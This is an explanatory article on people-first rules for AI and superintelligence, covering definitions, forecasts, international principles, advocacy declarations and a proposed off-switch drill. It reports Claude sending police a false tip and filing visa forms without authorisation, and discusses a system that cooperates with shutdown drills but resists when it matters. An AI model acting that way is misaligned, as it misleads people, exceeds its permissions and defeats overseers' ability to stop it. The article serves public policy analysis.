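# People-first rules for AI, and whether they can be written before superintelligence exists

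## Superintelligence, and the difference between guidelines and regulations

People-first rules for artificial intelligence are rules whose stated purpose is to put human safety, control, freedom or livelihoods ahead of faster AI development. Governments, AI companies and campaign groups have proposed such rules. Many of these proposals address superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the most capable people at nearly all intellectual work. No such system exists yet, so anyone drafting rules for one has to do so without being able to inspect it. Forecasters disagree by decades about when one might exist.

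### What counts as superintelligence

Superintelligence usually means any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in "virtually all domains of interest", a definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Hyper Intelligence*, a reference page from the engineering society IEEE, uses the phrase "virtually all" to separate superintelligence from systems that beat people at a limited set of tasks. A chess program that no grandmaster can beat is not superintelligent, because it can only play chess.

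OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has changed its definition of superintelligence. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, used the term for systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level ability across all kinds of tasks. In April 2026 the company published a policy paper with a different definition. Tiwari (2026), in *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI*, summarised it as outperforming the smartest humans even when they use AI. Goldman (2026), covering the same paper for Fortune in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, didn't mention that the humans could use AI.

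The wording about assistance matters because mathematicians with strong AI models can do more every year, so a system could outperform every unaided mathematician and still not meet the definition. Bostrom's "greatly" also sets a high standard, since it requires a wide margin. Outperforming the most capable people is a lower standard than either, and a system would probably meet it first. None of these is a legal definition, which has to give a court something it can apply.

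AGI is a lower level of capability than superintelligence, though people disagree about how capable a system must be to count as AGI. A table from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, reproduced on the blog Zbigatron, grades general systems against skilled adults: the 50th percentile for "competent" AGI, the 90th for "expert" and the 99th for "virtuoso". Superintelligence is the top level, where a system outperforms all humans.

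In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Shane Legg, the laboratory's co-founder, laid out a coarser scale. His "minimal AGI" can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. "Full AGI" can do the whole range of human thinking, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies, and superintelligence goes beyond that. Legg would accept that AGI had arrived once a system had passed all the typical human tasks, and teams of people with full access to the system had searched for months without finding a weak point.

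### What AI can do in December 2026

AI has arguably passed the best people in mathematics. Over ten days in November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists other results from the same ten days, some from a 16-year-old student who ran her own AI pipeline on a laptop. People still set the agenda and supplied the opening strategies. The best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

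AI systems also fail at easy tasks. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the company opened an institute for debating AGI in September 2026, its directors wrote that current systems still fail at some basic tasks, though they expected those gaps to close soon. In October Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a report on things Claude had done that nobody intended. Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted 20 visa forms on a State Department website. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) covers both stories, along with a study in which AI coding agents produced more code without producing more finished software. Human review was the bottleneck in that study, so the result partly reflects the limits of the reviewers.

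In April, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) described superintelligence as something that does not currently exist. In September, Legg told the Financial Times that it was too early to say that even AGI had been achieved.

### When it might arrive

Most public forecasts concern AGI, but each forecaster means something different by it. Legg forecasts minimal AGI, the lowest point on his own scale. His co-founder Demis Hassabis means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, as Kanchwala reported in October in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system that had learned only what people knew in 1911 would have to derive general relativity. He gave his new, earlier date for AGI in a magazine interview that 24matins' *Demis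 Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026) summarises.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a bar based on jobs. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records at predicting world events, when more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists.

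Forecasts of superintelligence itself are rarer. One comes from the AI 2027 group, whose scenario has AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with actual events, found that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and extended the timeline to match.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Arrival | Source |
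|---|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 50% chance by 2028, with full AGI three to six years after it | The Decoder |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Human-level cognition across a broad range | 2028 or 2029 | 24matins |
| Experts, April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AI beats strong professionals at non-physical work | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, median 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
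| Superforecasters, same survey | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if it happens, median 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026 | Superintelligence | Mid-2029, if progress stays at 65% of the scenario's pace | Lifland and Kokotajlo |

Hassabis's and Legg's timelines may be further apart than they look. Passing the Einstein Test would require a new scientific theory, which on Legg's scale takes full AGI, and he expects that around 2031 to 2034.

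The panel's median is some twenty years later than either man's date, partly because of how the question was worded. A system that a company kept for its own use would not count, because nobody could buy it, and neither would one that cost ten times as much as the people it replaced. The 2050 figure is also conditional. Multiplying the 80% by a half gives only about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050.

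In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, forecasts varied widely with the definition used. The median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) discuss the survey in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and people directed and reviewed it. Even when the definition stayed the same, changing how a question was framed could shift answers by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

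Past forecasts give some reason to lean early. Todd, who has made forecasts for the institute's panel, scored 18 months of predictions in October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of progress. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and AI experts were closer. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic about timing, and what they expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd's guess for FrontierMath at the end of 2026 was 32%, which was high for the panel. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies were at $100 billion by July.

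Panelists in the institute's survey expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours, up from an hour and a half. Anthropic's Mythos model was already in that range before the survey closed, at three hours and six minutes.

Those were mostly forecasts of test scores and revenue, which can be checked within months. None of the AGI dates in the table has arrived yet. Most forecasters were right to expect little effect on the wider economy, as Todd sees no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

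Some people have predicted much faster progress than occurred. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five that had been settled by August, four were wrong, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This is compatible with Todd's result, since the loudest predictions tend to be the boldest.

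Forecasters also revise their predictions both later and earlier. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* describes how Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their AGI dates later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. Their group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

### Guidelines, regulations and a few other terms

A guideline is a published principle or promise that no court or regulator can enforce. OpenAI issued one on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build it than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its future. A company can drop a promise like that without paying a fine. OpenAI's April policy paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), is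 even looser, calling its "people-first policy ideas" ambitious but "intentionally early and exploratory".

A regulation is a binding rule from a public authority, with legal consequences for breaking it. Examples include California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act, a safety and transparency law.

AI companies can treat guidelines and regulations quite differently. Goldman reports that Brockman, who signed the November promise, is also the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that has worked against the congressional candidate who wrote the RAISE Act. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI, told Goldman that the ideas in OpenAI's April paper were not wrong, but she objected to "the gap between naming the solutions and building real mechanisms".

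A guideline can become a regulation. In 2023 OpenAI proposed an international authority to inspect superintelligence projects. As a first step toward it, OpenAI suggested that companies volunteer to do some of what the authority might one day require. Individual countries would then put it into effect.

Many of these rules are aimed at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. Anthropic is currently one. The rules often call for safeguards, which are technical or organisational measures that prevent misuse of an AI system or loss of control over it. For example, after the police tip and the visa forms, Anthropic began cutting its internal tests off from the live internet.

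Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. AI 2027 describes an imagined case in which this process leads from automated coding to superintelligence in a year. In November 2025, OpenAI judged in *AI progress and recommendations* that systems able to solve the hardest competition problems seemed closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher. If AI takes over that research, superintelligence could arrive soon after AGI, and a forecast of one would be nearly a forecast of the other. The directors of the DeepMind Institute list loss of control over self-improving systems among their worries.

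### What a rule-writer does not know

The arrival date of superintelligence gets most of the attention. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of futures instead of assuming it will arrive in a particular year. Whether that means writing rules now is a separate dispute.

The abilities may be harder to predict than the date. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. By Todd's account, AI solved one in September 2026, and he had put the chance of that happening by December 2027 at 7%. Anyone who wrote a rule in 2024 based on the abilities experts expected next would have been almost thirty years off about mathematics, and would probably not have thought of visa forms.

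It is also unclear who will build superintelligence. In 2023 OpenAI said that the cost of building it was falling each year and that the number of groups trying was rising rapidly. It also said major governments might set up a joint project that absorbed existing efforts. A rule that named today's leading companies could therefore fail to cover a newcomer or a state.

OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that making a superintelligence safe was "an open research question". By November 2026 they were also warning that even if researchers built a perfectly aligned system, one whose goals matched what people intended, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

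## What people-first proposals ask for

The idea that AI should serve people is older than the current talk of superintelligence. International bodies wrote it down first, in general terms and with today's systems in mind. Companies and campaign groups have since applied it to systems that don't exist yet.

### The international principles

In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*. More than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society prepared it. The Recommendation asks everyone who builds or runs AI systems to respect human rights and democratic values, explain how the systems work, keep them safe, and answer for the results.

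Governments have revised the text twice. In 2023 they rewrote the definition of an AI system to make clear that it covers systems that generate content. In the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm.

Forty-seven jurisdictions have endorsed the OECD's AI principles, and none of them faces a penalty for ignoring them. *Evolving with innovation*, the OECD's blog post about the 2024 update, presents the lack of penalties as a strength because each country can fit the principles to its own circumstances. It also explains that the principles address tangible risks such as privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios", which presumably include superintelligence.

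UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a longer and more specific text, the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). All 193 member states adopted it in November 2021, according to AlgorithmWatch's *UNESCO adopts Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021). In it, the states agree that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance, that people should as a rule make life-and-death decisions, and that AI systems should not have legal personality. The states apply these rules "on a voluntary basis".

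The EU's AI Act is a regulation, so it is binding on companies. Its purpose clause, printed in the European Commission's *Article 1*, lists several aims: a better-functioning internal market, the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and support for innovation. The clause doesn't rank these aims, so a regulator who had to choose between protecting people and supporting innovation would have to look elsewhere in the Act for the answer.

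In the OECD text, governments likewise want an approach that "preserves economic incentives to innovate", and in the UNESCO text, members write that addressing ethical concerns should not hamper innovation. Both groups also want to protect the natural environment, so people aren't the only beneficiaries. "Human-centric" in these documents means that people's interests must count, whereas a people-first rule puts those interests ahead of faster AI development.

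The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has tried to make similar principles binding on states. It opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding international treaty meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

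So far the treaty binds nobody. In October 2026 the Dutch government's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a public record of the treaty's status, listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from Council of Europe members, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member, so all three are still missing.

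Each party also decides how to deal with private companies. Norway has declared that it will fully apply the treaty's principles and obligations to them. The EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". These declarations matter more than usual because private companies are building the most capable systems.

### Texts written with superintelligence in view

Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in November 2025 under Mustafa Suleyman, the head of its AI division. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes AI that would always work in the service of people, with "real restrictions on autonomy". Unlike Article 1, it ranks its aims, putting human interests before the research agenda and calling for "proactively avoiding harm and then accelerating". *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti,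 2025) reported that the company would accept less than maximum capability in exchange for control.

Suleyman uses "superintelligence" to mean a series of systems that each excel in one field, such as medicine or clean energy. By the usual definition, a system that can only diagnose illness would not be superintelligent. His main safety argument is that specialised systems will be easier to contain. For general superintelligence, he writes that nobody he has met has "a reassuring answer" to how anyone could guarantee safety. He also recognises that a developer who accepts limits may lose to one who doesn't. He says that solving this will take coordination between companies and governments, but he does not propose a mechanism for it.

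*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) came from a very different group, convened by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. About 90 political, community and thought leaders met behind closed doors in New Orleans in January 2026, and the organisers deliberately left out the big AI companies, according to *A Roadmap for AI, If Anyone Will Listen* (2026). In the institute's press release, Hardin (2026) lists faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions and progressive organisations among the coalition. The signatories now include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

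The coalition makes 33 demands. They include off-switches on powerful systems and a ban on designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves or resist shutdown. The coalition also wants criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm, and a prohibition on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met.

Suleyman has also signed the declaration, although his own team has "superintelligence" in its name. Perhaps he thinks the prohibition does not cover his specialised systems. Nobody can show that it does, because the declaration does not define superintelligence.

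*The AI Roadmap*, from the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit critical of the technology industry, has a shorter list of seven principles. They cover much of the same ground, from safety testing to internationally agreed limits. Its most distinctive demand is that AI companies should owe the public a duty of care, a legal obligation to prevent harm they can foresee. That obligation should be stronger for technologies with more influence on people's lives.

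OpenAI published its April 2026 paper, subtitled "Ideas to Keep People First", to start a discussion. It is 13 pages long, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Calls for New Industrial Policy as Superintelligence Era Approaches*. An interview notice from The President's Tech Brief describes the paper as developed with the company's frontier researchers; Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy operations, presented it. To keep the discussion going, OpenAI offered research grants of up to $100,000, with up to $1 million in credits for its models, and planned a series of meetings in Washington. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses and closed the inbox.

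The paper's three guiding principles, quoted at length in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, are to share prosperity broadly, mitigate risks, and "democratize access and agency". Much of the press coverage focused on the paper's economic measures, such as a public wealth fund. Later that month, Altman (2026) gave a separate list of principles for OpenAI itself in *Our principles*. He wrote that AI labs should not be the only ones making the key decisions about AI, and that OpenAI might at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". This admission is useful because most of these texts present their demands as if all of them could be met at once.

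### Five interests

Most of the demands protect one of five interests: safety, human control, personal freedom, livelihood, or a say in decisions. The table gives examples of each.

| Interest | International principles | Texts about superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Systems that pose no unreasonable risk, even under foreseeable misuse (OECD) | Tests of chatbots for mental-health harms before release (*The Pro-Human AI Declaration*) |
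| Human control | Final human decision where the effects are irreversible or a matter of life and death (UNESCO) | AI that stays "subordinate" and "controllable" (Suleyman) |
| Personal freedom | No social scoring or mass surveillance (UNESCO) | Control over one's own data and likeness (Center for Humane Technology) |
| Livelihood | Training and social protection for displaced workers (OECD) | Access to work and a living wage (Center for Humane Technology) |
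| A say in decisions | Participation by marginalised groups and the wider public (UNESCO) | Key decisions about AI made through democratic processes (Altman) |

Human control of AI doesn't give everyone a say in decisions about it. If a company's chief executive can switch off its most powerful system, a human is in control, but no one else has a say. Altman warns of a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, and the Pro-Human coalition wants democratic support for any decision to transform work or civic life with AI.

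By personal freedom, Altman mostly means the freedom to use AI, with as much latitude as the company can reasonably allow, while the coalition and the Center for Humane Technology mostly mean freedom from AI surveillance, manipulation and chatbots that foster emotional dependence. These two aims conflict over AI companions. One of Suleyman's three hopes for humanist superintelligence is a "perfect and cheap" AI companion for everyone who wants one, yet the declaration he signed opens with a warning about a race to replace humans, including as companions. Suleyman would presumably reply that his companions will support human connection, as he says in the essay, but people may struggle to stop using a product they find perfect.

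The Pro-Human declaration says surprisingly little about livelihoods, given how many unions were involved. It asks in one clause for prosperity to be shared broadly, but doesn't promise anyone a job or an income. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest American union federation, supported the spirit of the declaration and added its own statement with eight further policies on matters such as collective bargaining and worker training. The institute also objected to treating AI adoption as inevitable, which OpenAI's paper more or less does.

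Voters seem to like the general idea. In a poll of 1,004 likely American voters published with the declaration, 80% wanted humans in charge of AI with strong oversight and limits, and 10% preferred fast, lightly regulated development. The Future of Life Institute ran the poll, and one option combined several attractive things. But Gallup, which has no stake in the declaration, also found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, as *A Roadmap for AI, If Anyone Will Listen* reports. In the same research, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Neither poll included a question about which interest should give way when two conflict.

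### When safety and human control conflict

Medicine is a good test of people-first rules because a rule that keeps a doctor in charge could leave patients worse off. In 2021, UNESCO's member states asked governments to ensure that humans always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. Four years later, Suleyman reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system had solved 85% of the case challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors solved about 20% at most and ordered more expensive tests.

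Suppose the system, left alone, gets 85 of 100 such cases right, but a doctor has to sign off on each diagnosis and overrules the system ten times. If the doctor picks those ten no better than chance, eight or nine of the rejected diagnoses were correct. For the signature to help patients, the doctor has to find the system's 15 mistakes and also know the right answer to them, in cases that most doctors can't solve. If the doctor never overrules the system, the signature has no effect on anyone's health and only provides a person to hold responsible.

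These numbers exaggerate the problem. The journal picks its cases for their difficulty, and doctors do far better on ordinary illnesses. Microsoft was also reporting on its own product, and a printed case is easier to work with than a frightened patient who leaves things out. The system's mistakes might also be ones a doctor would spot just by looking at the patient. So these numbers don't prove that sign-off does harm. A hospital could find out by comparing how patients fare with and without it.

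If requiring human sign-off led to more deaths, the texts would differ on whether to keep it. UNESCO's text is inconsistent, since its health chapter requires a human decision every time while its general principles accept that people may cede control "in limited contexts" because a system works better. Another paragraph tells governments to settle such tensions case by case, with attention to proportionality. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* says people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions", so a hospital could let the system work alone, provided it met a doctor's duties of care and informed consent.

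One reasonable compromise is for people to decide which kinds of decisions the system may make, instead of approving each one. A medical board would choose which diagnoses the system may make unaided, publish the system's error rate, and withdraw permission if the rate rose. Patients could still ask for a doctor. Irreversible treatments, such as amputation, would still need a human signature, which fits UNESCO's special concern for irreversible decisions.

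That would work as long as the board understood medicine well enough to supervise. Doctors who no longer diagnose will get worse at it, and their successors may never learn. The Pro-Human coalition has a clause against systems that "enfeeble" their users but offers no way to measure enfeeblement. If a system outperformed every doctor at everything, the board could still count recoveries and deaths, but it might not know why the system chose one treatment over another.

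### Turning a principle into a rule

In 2021, UNESCO's members recognized that principles alone would not be enough and called for international standards with "measurable, testable levels of safety and transparency". The off-switch demand in the Pro-Human declaration shows how much work such standards take. The coalition wants powerful AI systems to have mechanisms that let human operators "promptly shut them down". The demand is hard to disagree with, but a company could claim that almost any mechanism meets it, because nobody has defined which systems count as powerful, how fast is prompt, or how an outsider would know that the mechanism works.

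A version that someone could test might read like this:

> A company that runs a covered AI system must be able to stop every copy on the computers it controls within 15 minutes of an order from a named duty officer. At least twice a year, an outside assessor will order a stop without warning and time it. A company that fails may not release a new system until it passes a repeat test.

The 15-minute figure is made up. A regulator would have to weigh how much damage a system could do in that time against how long it takes to stop the system safely, since hospitals and power grids may depend on it by then. OECD governments had this or something similar in mind when they wrote that people should be able to decommission a system "safely". Someone also has to decide which systems are powerful enough to be "covered".

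This rule is attractive for superintelligence because the assessor needs a stopwatch and a right of entry, but doesn't need to know what the system can do. The duty falls on the company. The rule would make as much sense for a system ten times as capable, although the time limit might have to be shorter.

The drill has two large gaps. It doesn't reach copies that other people have downloaded and run themselves, and a system able to resist a shutdown might cooperate with every drill and resist only when it mattered. The coalition addresses the second problem by banning designs that can resist shutdown, but timing a shutdown doesn't help enforce that ban. An assessor would need to understand the system itself, which may not be possible with superintelligence.

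Some demands can't be fully turned into rules. The coalition also writes that AI should not supplant "the foundational relationships that give life meaning". A legislator could turn a small part of that into a rule, for example by banning companion apps from messaging children at night, but most of it would remain a hope about how people will live.

### Whether companies write these texts for themselves

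Critics accused OpenAI of marketing soon after its paper appeared. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the paper with SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits of frontier models, incident reports, safety protocols before release and protection for whistleblowers. The bill would also have set up a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. OpenAI's paper proposes auditing, incident reporting and wider access to AI, but the company opposed SB 1047 and, after the legislature passed it, lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did.

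Salvaggio himself offers a kinder explanation: OpenAI may have objected to a single state regulating AI, or to the details of the bill, rather than to its goals. That is possible, since many people favour a policy in general but dislike a particular bill.

Salvaggio's other examples are harder to explain away, because they concern things OpenAI could do without any law. The paper proposes structured ways for the public to influence how AI systems behave, and Salvaggio writes that OpenAI "could implement this tomorrow". The paper also recommends that governments strengthen public bodies that work on AI safety. OpenAI once promised 20% of its computing power to its own safety team, but by Salvaggio's account the team got 1% or 2%, on ageing hardware, before the company dissolved it.

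More favourable readers agree about the motive. Gardels, the editor-in-chief of Noema, thinks suspicion of Big Tech's proposals is warranted, but still finds the paper "more visionary and comprehensive" than anything politicians have produced. The Searchlight Institute, an American policy group, also starts from the company's obvious financial interest. Its *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* finds a solid foundation of redistributive ideas and advises lawmakers to hold OpenAI to them. For instance, OpenAI is now on record supporting the kind of electricity grid fund that Searchlight favours, and Searchlight hopes Congress will remember that.

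Searchlight has the most practical advice, but SB 1047 is a reason to doubt that it will work. By Salvaggio's account, the bill's risk-management measures resembled ones that Altman had called for in testimony to Congress. He was on record then too, but his company opposed the bill. A company's published principles are weak evidence of what it will support once a bill contains deadlines and penalties, though they are good evidence of which ideas it finds safe to endorse.

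A self-serving proposal can also be right. Whether outside audits are a good idea, for example, doesn't depend on who suggests them. A company's self-interest probably shows most in what it leaves out and which interests it stresses. Salvaggio notes that OpenAI would like governments to treat access to AI like access to electricity, possibly with subsidies, which would help poor communities and increase OpenAI's sales.

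Microsoft's essay deserves the same scrutiny because the company had a commercial interest in publishing it. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that the essay appeared just after Microsoft had renegotiated its deal with OpenAI, when it was trying to catch up in an expensive race. The essay ends with a recruitment pitch. The Pro-Human coalition avoided this conflict of interest by excluding companies, but that also excluded the people who know most about how the systems work.

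### Whether human interests should always come first

All of these proposals assume that the interests of AI systems, if they have any, don't compete with those of people. Philosophers say that a being has moral status if its interests count for their own sake, as a dog's interest in avoiding pain does. If some AI systems had moral status, putting people first in every case would be harder to justify.

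Anthropic has begun to act on that possibility, though it describes itself as highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward its models, as Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models*. The ban took effect in November and covers only extreme cases, so users can still lose their temper, write dark fiction or do research.

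Suleyman objects to protecting the welfare of AI models for two reasons. He argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer, so there is nothing to protect. According to a December TechSpot report, he also considers such protection "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

The second objection does not depend on the first. Someone who thought that models might suffer could still worry that a model taught to value its own welfare would resist being shut down. But this objection applies to what companies teach their models, while Anthropic's ban covers how users treat them. A company could forbid cruelty without mentioning it in training, although later models will probably read about the ban somewhere.

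The ban also deprives people of almost nothing, since hardly anyone has a serious interest in needless cruelty to a chatbot. The off-switch drill is a harder case because, if the system had moral status, the assessor would be halting a being twice a year to check that people could. Most people would probably still want the drill, and a rule can allow it while giving an AI system's interests some weight. Laws against animal cruelty take roughly this approach, protecting animals while still allowing people to eat meat.

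The room for such a compromise depends on what "first" means. Suleyman wants AI that puts human interests "above everything else", which leaves very little room. The *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, a pledge about human dignity and AI, makes the weaker claim that intelligence does not give artificial systems "equality of moral worth with humans". A person could accept that and still think it wrong to torment such a system.

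The texts agree on the separate question of legal personality, which they oppose for AI systems. UNESCO's members oppose it because they hold that a person or an organisation must always be responsible for what a system does. The Center for Humane Technology suspects that companies want personhood for their products to escape blame. Neither argument depends on whether AI systems can suffer. The law already grants legal personality to companies, which have no feelings, and usually not to animals that do.

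The Pro-Human coalition goes further, asking developers not to design systems "such that they deserve personhood", which implies that a system could deserve it. This rule would be very difficult to enforce because there is no agreed test for when a system deserves personhood, and Anthropic can't tell whether its own models are anywhere near that point.

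## Writing rules early or waiting for evidence

A legislature could pass something like the off-switch drill this year, or it could wait until it can examine a more capable system and write a better rule then. People argued over this choice for other technologies long before AI, and discussions of it often start from the same book.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about it. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote (quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

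*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have changed how cars worked, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Today everyone can see the problems, but the car is hard to change because too many other things depend on it as it is.

More research in 1908 might not have helped much. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that young technologies are still changing, and that their effects only show up once people have built products and used them on a large scale. Some of what rule-writers want to know about superintelligence may also emerge only after it has been built and widely used.

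Collingridge also proposed a remedy, but Genus and Stirling find in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that people cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work. He thought better prediction was hopeless, so he advised making decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. He also wanted society to keep several technical options open, and to prefer many small units to a few huge ones that need specialised, expensive infrastructure. The frontier AI industry, with its giant data centres, is close to the opposite of what he recommended.

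Croy objects that being able to correct mistakes costs money, and someone has to decide how much to spend on it. In 1908 nobody could have worked out the cost of monitoring air pollution, because nobody knew it would need monitoring. So Collingridge's remedy needs some of the prediction he had given up on. Croy thinks partial prediction is usually possible, and points out that the effects of the electric car were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car were in 1908. The use of AI in cyberattacks, which people can already study, is probably like the electric car in this respect, while whatever a superintelligence might do is probably more like the 1908 car.

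### The case for waiting

An early rule may aim at the wrong danger. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives this reason for holding back in 2023 and 2024. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he recalls that his company already thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but didn't know what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. A law written then could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the main problem.

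Amodei writes that if a company fixes its list of requirements for future models in advance, items that hardly matter are very likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list at all. He says Anthropic has seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. The 95% sounds more like an illustration than a measurement, and Amodei runs a company that such laws would bind. But given how badly researchers misjudged AI's progress in mathematics, it's plausible that a list of dangers from 2023 would also have aged badly. It is much harder for a legislature to rewrite a law than for Anthropic to rewrite its own policy.

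Early rules can also protect the companies already ahead. Sarma and colleagues warn that large companies can absorb compliance costs that start-ups can't, and that barriers to open-source development could concentrate power in a few laboratories. A rule that costs $20 million a year to follow would close a start-up with 30 employees but barely affect a company with billions in revenue. For a people-first rule, this is worse than a loss of efficiency, because such rules are meant partly to keep a handful of companies from controlling AI. Rules may also discourage research, and nobody can measure how many discoveries are lost as a result.

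Early rules can also be hard to repeal, a problem that Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, discuss in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). The American government eventually dropped its restrictions on encryption software, but only after court rulings and executive action. Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of measures that restrict people before any harm has appeared, burden companies instead of the criminals who misuse their products, or bypass normal lawmaking.

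Kapoor and Narayanan expect restrictions on AI to grow. If a government limits access to the best models and open models catch up within months, it will have to restrict the open models too, and then perhaps license every release. They ask anyone who proposes such measures to say in advance where they would stop, which seems a fair request.

### The case for acting early

Some harms can't be undone. If the danger is an engineered pandemic or a system that people can no longer control, those who wait for conclusive evidence before writing rules may not get it until the disaster happens.

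In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, compares this to the start of COVID-19. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two ways of thinking about the virus. Some people extrapolated from its growth in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, while others thought that predicting one required too many unproven assumptions. The group writes that people should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for certainty. It admits that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, but it objects to people who are very unsure whether something is safe and then act as if they were sure it is.

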